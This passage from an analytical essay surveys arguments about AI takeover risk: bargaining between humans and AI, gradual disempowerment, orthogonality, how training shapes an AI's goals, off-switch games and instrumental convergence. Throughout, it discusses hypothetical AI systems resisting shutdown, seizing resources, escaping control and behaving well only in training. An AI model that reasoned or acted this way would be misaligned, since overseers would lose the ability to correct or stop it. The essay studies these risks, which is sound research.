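$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}.$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but if $d$ is below 0.9994, no number is enough. With one exchange a day, that threshold corresponds to a discount of about 20 per cent a year, and a patient AI could easily discount by less. With one exchange a year, the AI would have to discount by less than 0.06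 per cent a year.

Even with contracts, war remains possible if each side expects the other to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from conflicts in which neither side could expect to replace the other's workers with copies of its own.

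They also quote a less encouraging example, a historian's account of how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy Jewish merchants and used the money to find more victims. The seizures damaged Portuguese trade, but the Inquisition kept what it took. A population of AI copies could have the same problem if one group profited from seizing property while the others lost their trading partners.

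### How much power the argument allows

Salib and Goldstein's proposal applies to moderately powerful AI systems. They accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate with people if it could defeat them with negligible losses and had no use for their labour. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, with weapons that left everything valuable intact and killed people too quickly for them to destroy it out of spite.

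In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting. Any peace that gives each side more than that is better for both. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, the AI expects about 98 per cent from fighting and people expect about 1 per cent. Peace is still better for both sides, but only if people accept less than 2 per cent.

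In a rich enough world, 2 per cent might be plenty. But the AI would have to trust people to keep the agreement, and people would have to trust the AI not to demand more as it grew stronger.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate, which might remove the incentive for peace. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and privacy. A self-replicating, adaptive AI would already be doing what those limits are meant to prevent. Their proposal could help before such a system escaped control, or if people could still find and stop unauthorised copies. It offers much less protection against a system that no court can restrain.

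### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their bargaining power without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need them. People influence the institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

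A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. One that relies on an army of citizens can't mistreat them too badly, because the soldiers might refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did the policing, both reasons to treat citizens well would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

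In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Nobody has to plan either outcome. Each company replaces its workers because its competitors do, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

Political remedies could create new dependence. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on a state that no longer relied on them. Pensioners already live partly on state payments, and governments look after them in part because they vote. But pensioners have working relatives, and the state still relies on human officials and soldiers. Pensioners show that people can keep their influence after they stop working, but not that everyone could do so at once.

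Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out organised resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but people in the past have often noticed such changes and fought them. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. People who fear losing their place could therefore resist long before AI could replace them.

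This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, though Jedlička expects that the resulting conflict could be very disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they became effective. Much then depends on when people resist. A strike by power station workers can force a government to negotiate today, but it would achieve little once the stations could run without them.

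## What such a system would want

If people had nothing left to trade and no bargaining power, their safety would depend on what the system wanted. Premise 4 is that it would not value people for their own sake. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would have to value them. If they are wrong, whether the system valued people would depend on what its developers trained into it.

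### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills are useful for any end, so a very intelligent system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, such as a system that urgently wants to be unintelligent, which might not stay intelligent for long.

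The thesis is about what is possible. Premise 4 requires a much stronger claim, that the systems people actually build will probably lack concern for people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an online forum, complains that people often argue for the weak claim and then behave as if they had established the strong one. When the post's author polled readers, 14 of 16 took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. (A differently worded poll gave the opposite result, so the confusion may be less common than that.)

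Getting from the weak claim to the strong one takes evidence that developers will miss their target, and counting possible goals doesn't provide it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit such a tiny target in such an enormous space of possible goals without a specific reason. The specific reason is that developers are aiming at it. Nearly all possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but nearly all published books make sense because people write them to make sense.

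Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012. The most capable general systems have since come from imitating human writing, so it is no longer obvious that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes his argument that, if this version were true, nobody could regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) also reports his observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won Nobel Prizes in physics, were enthusiastic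 Nazis. Even if no great scientist had supported the Nazis, the evidence would come only from people who had human emotions and a human upbringing as well as high intelligence.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more careful version of this argument, which Dung also discusses. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may depend on each other, so a system that failed to learn one might do badly at the other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support.

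Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A paperclip-maker could write excellent papers on ethics and predict which of its actions people would condemn, without this affecting what it did. Bostrom makes a similar point using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

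Some philosophers think that moral knowledge must motivate whoever has it. Their view requires both *moral realism*, the claim that there are objective moral truths, and *moral internalism*, the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. If both are true, a superintelligent system that discovered the moral truths would be motivated to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

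Even if both views are true, they may not protect anyone. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not have prevented the deaths.

The moral truth also may not favour people. If maximising pleasure were all that mattered, a system with perfect moral insight might replace human bodies with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has considered this possibility and suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

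### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different objection. They think the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. People can also ask whether a goal is worth having, so a system that greatly exceeded them at everything should be able to ask that too.

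Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the standard story, the system realises that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why its insight should stop there. They argue that a system that thought only about moves on the board would be harmless, while one that could think about bribery and murder could also think about ethics.

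Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could think about ethics but would have no reason to change its goal. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

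Such a system might change its goal under pressure. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker calculates that accepting would result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal.

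Häggström's reply works for a system with one clear goal, but it is less convincing for current models, whose goals may be vague and numerous and may vary between settings. Such a model might well revise a goal as people do, by comparing it with the other things it cares about. The result would depend on what those things were. A system might reason its way to more concern for people if it already had some, but otherwise it would have nothing to start from. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a capable system could reconsider its goals, but this doesn't make concern for people the likely result.

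### How developers train goals into a model

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate human text by predicting the next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, the penalty for its error is

$$-\ln p.$$

This penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50 per cent chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. Some internal record of what grief is and what comforts people helps a model predict the next word in a letter of condolence. A model that has processed billions of pages has therefore learned a lot about what people value, though at this stage it has learned to continue the writing of cruel people as well as kind ones.

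The most common way of rewarding a model afterwards is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. Developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

Many developers also use written principles. In "constitutional AI", which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and its judgements serve as the reward. Developers can write concern for people directly into the principles, which they cannot do with a game score.

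None of these methods writes a goal into the weights, so a model can end up like the website agent that pursued a green light instead of a working site. A model whose goal is people's wellbeing and one whose only goal is high ratings will both tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Their behaviour might differ only once ratings no longer depended on anyone's health, or once the model no longer needed ratings. A self-sufficient AI would no longer need them, and developers cannot put a model in that situation during training to test how it behaves.

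Dung draws a more pessimistic conclusion from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward, however pointless, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles picking up points instead of playing the game. In these cases, a system's skill doesn't depend on what it is rewarded for, much as Bostrom's thesis would suggest. Dung leaves open whether this holds for a system that can do a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, since learning them might require particular kinds of reward.

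### Real concern or a likeness of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to produce a mix of strange drives that together lead to good behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. In their example, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth movements of its arm, bright colours, or approving looks from its owner, any of which would lead it to paint the barn. A much more intelligent version might find ways to get more of what it liked without a barn or an owner.

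They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured desires that usually led to children, such as the desire for sex, but people then invented contraception, which lets them satisfy that desire without having children.

In an essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic shortly afterwards, argues that this comparison is weaker than it looks. Evolution could not have made early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness while it is still imitating text, before developers start rewarding it for acting on them, so developers can reinforce concepts the model already has. A model could still understand harmlessness without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape what the model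 wants.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count evidence in only one direction. If a chatbot's strange outburst is evidence that giving an AI good goals is hard, then the fact that models often behave well in unfamiliar situations must be evidence that it is easier than pessimists feared. He is struck by how much fairly basic training methods have achieved.

He is right about the counting, but good behaviour in a new conversation is only modest evidence of how the system would behave in a world where it no longer needed anybody. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if people understood them properly.

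### How human-like safe motives must be

Yudkowsky and Soares think even small errors in an AI's goals would be fatal. If a system pushes the whole world as hard as it can towards a slightly wrong goal, anything the goal leaves out may disappear. For instance, a system with the goal of making people smile might find it easier to paralyse their faces in a smile than to make them happy.

Carlsmith accepts this for systems that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but he disagrees that developers need to build such systems. He would rather they built AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. These refusals apply to actions, whatever outcome the AI prefers, so this approach leaves more room for error. The AI's idea of a perfect world doesn't have to match anyone else's as long as it won't take the world by force. Carlsmith compares this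 with software that recognises cats. It makes some mistakes that no person would, which suggests that it works differently from human vision, but it is still reliable enough to use.

In the original argument's inequality, this safety comes mostly from $R$, the other reasons to leave people alone, rather than from $F$, people's value for their own sake. A system could therefore be safe even if Premise 4 were true of it.

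Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. An AI that strongly wanted some outcome might look for a harmful action that its refusals didn't cover. It might also behave well in training just to avoid being changed. And the developers would have to get the refusals right before the first time a failure would be catastrophic. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the strange drives of systems more intelligent than people.

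His proposal also works best before an AI is replicating out of control. An AI that reliably refused to escape or seize resources wouldn't get to that point on its own. If one did, its refusals would probably have failed, or somebody would have removed them, as anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can do.

### Pure imitators

If strange drives come from reward, developers could in principle leave reward out of training. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training discourages bad imitation.

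A commenter objected that nobody has ever taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history is no evidence of what people would do with such power. Another commenter replied that few people want unlimited wealth or power, and that those who do mostly want admiration, which requires other people. The objector was not reassured, and thought that probably at least one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it.

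The objection weakens the first half of the argument more than the second. Many people might seize power, but hardly any would want everyone dead. A system that faithfully imitated people probably wouldn't want that either, but it might treat people it had no use for the way people have often treated animals they had no use for.

The argument is only partly reassuring about current agents, because they are not pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which they consider a real threat. Developers train those planning agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Today's agents start as imitators and then receive a lot of training for competence. How much of the imitation survives is an open question.

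### An AI that has to ask

A different approach is to give the AI a goal that refers to people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once (which includes disabling the off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

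*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking without asking is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0.

If Rob asks, Alice will approve the booking only if it is good for her. There is a 60 per cent chance of this, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses, and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth

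$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18,$$

which is 8 more than booking at once. Rob gains by leaving Alice in control, because her refusal prevents the bookings that would have been bad for her.

In general, if $v$ is the unknown value of the action and $E$ means the average over everything the AI thinks possible, the gain from asking is

$$E[\max(v, 0)] - \max(E[v], 0).$$

The value to the AI of asking a human before it acts is never negative if the human always chooses correctly and asking takes no time or effort. The value is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, but it shrinks as the AI becomes more confident about what the human wants.

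| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Value of booking at once | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, Rob is certain that Alice would approve, so it would learn nothing useful from her answer. If asking took any time or trouble, Rob would do better not to ask.

Mistakes make the effect stronger. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer, or Rob mishears her, with a small probability $e$. In the middle row, asking is then worth $40.5 - 41e$, which falls below 40 once $e$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the first row, asking is worth $18 - 26e$, and Rob should keep asking until $e$ reaches about 31 per cent. An AI that is already fairly sure what people want will therefore stop listening to them at a much lower rate of error.

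Sometimes an AI should keep people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a very capable AI might see most adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not perfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that if the AI knows things that people don't, it may avoid shutdown even when it is helping someone perfectly rational. For example, if Rob knew that every other hotel was full but couldn't tell Alice, her refusal might leave her sleeping at the station.

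Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their model learns about people only from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. An AI that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, study people until it knew enough, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more generally that once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. An AI that can foresee this may resist shutdown from the start so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

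This would do no harm if the AI had learned the right thing. Alice doesn't need a veto over an assistant that always books the hotel she would have chosen. Commenting on a defence of Russell's approach, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that uncertainty doesn't keep an AI correctable after it has considered all the evidence, so its developers still have to give it a way of learning that ends at the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) shows what could happen otherwise, using the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and might be willing to ask, but no answer about colours will make it give up the paperclips.

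In the off-switch game, people therefore have two kinds of value to the AI. Their instrumental value as a source of information falls towards zero as the AI learns. But if the AI's goal really is to give people what they want, they also matter as the people it is trying to help, and that value remains after it has stopped asking them questions.

Even that depends on how the goal refers to people. Neth notes that an AI could have a reason to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the goal were only to leave no human preference unsatisfied, a world without humans would meet it. Neth also points out that the design of current language models has no obvious counterpart to Rob's calculation, so developers could not simply set a model's uncertainty to a safe level.

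### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued that people would not be able to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves by dominating them. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people after it became far more powerful than they were. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

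Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts is a direct attempt to make premise 4 false. Maternal care doesn't depend on people being useful, since babies are not, and it would not fade as the AI learned more about people. Mothers also don't usually want to get rid of their maternal instincts, which fits Häggström's argument that a system would protect the goals it already had.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing at the same conference. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and Hinton's comparison puts humans in the position of a baby, who has very little agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans.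 But a good mother doesn't submit to her child when the child wants something harmful, so the two proposals would lead to different behaviour whenever people asked for something that was bad for them.

The comparison with mothers also doesn't explain how to train an AI to care about people. Maternal care evolved over millions of years, with the help of hormones and a long period of physical closeness, and it still fails in some mothers. Developers would have to produce it by rewarding outputs, and a model that had only learned to sound motherly would earn the same reward as one that cared.

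Mothers also generally care far more about their own children than about anyone else's. Evolution favoured this because children carry copies of their mothers' genes. For a self-replicating AI, the nearest equivalent of a child would be another copy of itself.

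## Why goals of many kinds could conflict with people

An AI that cared only about its own copies, or only about paperclips, would have no reason to act against people unless they hindered its goal. Premise 5 is that people would hinder it. The usual argument for this premise is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. If those means include things that people own or control, the system could come into conflict with people whatever its final goal.

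### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Extra computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody had programmed it to do either of these things. He called such tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless developers explicitly counteracted them.

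Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, with a list of things that would be useful to almost any intelligent system:

- staying in existence, if its goal concerns the future;
- keeping its present goals;
- becoming more intelligent and developing better technology;
- acquiring resources, such as space, matter and energy.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. People file tax returns without any inner urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things. An AI could resist shutdown for a similar reason, without fearing death.

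Bostrom thought that software able to copy itself might have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve any particular copy. A self-replicating AI might therefore let people switch off one copy but resist an attempt to retrain them all.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that stops wanting paperclips and starts wanting stamps isn't failing at any goal it still has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but a system like Häggström's paperclip-maker would still normally refuse to let anyone rewrite its goal.

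### Three ways people could be in the way

People use land, energy and materials that the system could use for something else. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's later example of an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would calculate more digits, so it would never have enough. Gallow also quotes Yudkowsky's line that people consist of atoms an AI could use for something else. Farmland and power stations would be far more useful to most systems than those atoms. Everyone alive weighs about half a billion tonnes together, roughly a quarter of the steel the world makes in a year.

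People can also switch the system off or change its goals. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that they do, a system with a 50-year plan has only a 36 per cent chance of finishing it. If the plan takes a week, the risk is about 0.04 per cent, which is hardly worth trying to reduce.

Finally, anyone who has built one very capable AI can probably build another with different goals, which might compete with the first for the same chips and electricity. Even people too weak to defeat the first AI themselves could build a system capable of defeating it. This risk to the first AI would remain as long as people had the chips and skill to train new models.

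### What independence changes

An AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, but it would have less to lose as it came to depend on people less. Let $s$ be the share of the system's output that would stop if people vanished, and let $g$ be the proportion by which the remaining output would grow if the system took over everything people now use. Removing people increases its output only if

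$$(1-s)(1+g) > 1.$$

Today $s$ is close to 1, so no realistic gain could make up for the loss. If $g$ were 25 per cent, the system would gain overall once $s$ fell below 20 per cent. At full self-sufficiency, $s$ is zero and any gain outweighs the loss.

But independence also makes people less of a threat to the system. A system that runs its own power stations on several continents is much harder to switch off than one in a rented data centre. If people can no longer stop it, it has less reason to act against them first. The risk of being switched off would give it the strongest reason to attack while it could survive without people but they could still stop it. After that, its main reasons for conflict would be the resources people use and the rivals they might build.

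### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom made the case in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

An agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. Once it enters a room, it must stay there for ever. The agent knows the daily reward in each room and wants the highest average reward over an unlimited future, so only the room it ends up in matters. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards treats each one as an independent random number between 0 and 1.

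The left door is best only if A has the highest reward of the four rooms. Each room is equally likely to have it, so

$$P(\text{right is best}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

With $n$ rooms on the right, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, or 99.9 per cent for 1,000 rooms. If room A stands for being switched off and the other rooms for things the agent could do while running, most possible goals favour staying on.

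The rewards don't have to be evenly spread. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 5 and 100, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 orders. Room A gets the highest reward in six of them, and the right door is best in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Suppose the outcomes an agent can reach after one action include a relabelled copy of those it can reach after another, and it has no other route to either set. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them to outcomes favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends if a ghost touches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of situations open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

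Turner and colleagues define the *power* of being in a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$R(s)$ is the reward in that state, $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there, and $E$ is the average over the possible reward functions. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, with a reward one step later counting for $\gamma$ times as much. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. For a very patient agent, the corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three random rewards, and room A has a power of 1/2.

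The result requires a patient agent. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so it just compares the reward in room A with the reward in the corridor. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the tendency disappears.

The theorem covers agents that make the best possible choice in a finite world, but no trained system does this in a complicated world. The theorem also doesn't address how an agent's choices affect people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to take it from others.

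Pursuing power doesn't always lead to conflict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

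### What the counting depends on

The figure of three in four depends on drawing the rewards for rooms B, C and D separately. If the agent values the three rooms equally, because to it each is just a way of being switched on, there are only two rewards to compare, and the right door is best half the time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on a similar point. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that an intelligent agent would see a thousand ways of counting sheep as much the same as being shut down. Thorstad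 has some sympathy with that reply, but it abandons the state-counting that was the reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown.

Gallow starts from the same assumption of random goals but reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, she may dislike interrupting the calculation to conquer anyone. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Among $n$ acts, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least $1/2^{n-1}$, or at least 25 per cent when there are three.

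Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The third fits the example of the two doors. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and he doubts that the three he does find would lead Sia to remove people. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, because agents are always forcing decisions on one another.

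He also shows that wanting more choices differs from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

The roulette result has the same weakness as the theorem it is meant to correct. It treats being alive after one round and being alive after two as separate prizes with unrelated values. An agent that simply wanted to be alive would take the safe option. We can't predict much about a real system from Gallow's results or Turner and colleagues' until someone specifies which differences between outcomes the system cares about.

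Even when the rewards are independent, most goals may favour the less powerful position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a power of 2/3, yet north is best only one time in three. This can happen because power is an average. A route that gives a reward of 10 one time in three and 4 otherwise averages 6, but a route that always gives 5 is better two times in three.

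### Useful, but at what price

A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become billionaires. Gallow uses a similar example to distinguish what is useful from what is worth pursuing. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the effort and resources it would take, the chance of failure and what else the agent could do with its time.

Thorstad points out that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. For the fear of catastrophe to be justified, he argues, an AI would have to seek so much power that it permanently disempowered humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

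Thorstad also objects to treating a trained system's goals as a random draw. He uses his own values as an example, assigning 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those two numbers would make him prefer robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to have become one. In the same way, the number of bad goals an AI could have had is little evidence of which goal it will get from training.

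He is right about that, and the assumption that rewards are drawn at random is the one that fails most clearly for real systems. Turner and colleagues themselves noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

But Thorstad's main reason for expecting restraint is that a trained agent would have other values, which challenges premise 4 of the six-premise argument. If premise 4 is true, and the system places no value on people for their own sake, it is more like an unscrupulous customer in the bank. The customer may still leave the money alone because of the guards or because the safe is nearly empty, even though the money would be useful.

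Tarsney offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence that doesn't require counting rooms. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to prefer the first. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with practically any goal would prefer it.

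But most real choices involve giving something up, and then the ranking often fails. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of power. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
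|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one of the four is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to promote the one good outcome. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on which kind of agent it is.

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better for achieving any goal. He concludes that instrumental convergence lets us predict more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one among many competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. The AI in the scenario, which can copy itself and run its own industry, might be closer to the first case, though perhaps not if its copies competed with one another.

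*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the argument about random goals. It treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from assumptions about persistence rather than from an average over possible goals. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

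Premise 5 requires only that the system have an incentive, which it does if $C$, the disadvantage to it of having people around, is above zero. That is plausible for a system with ambitious, long-term goals. Premise 6 addresses whether $C$ outweighs the reasons for leaving people alone.

### Goals that would leave people alone

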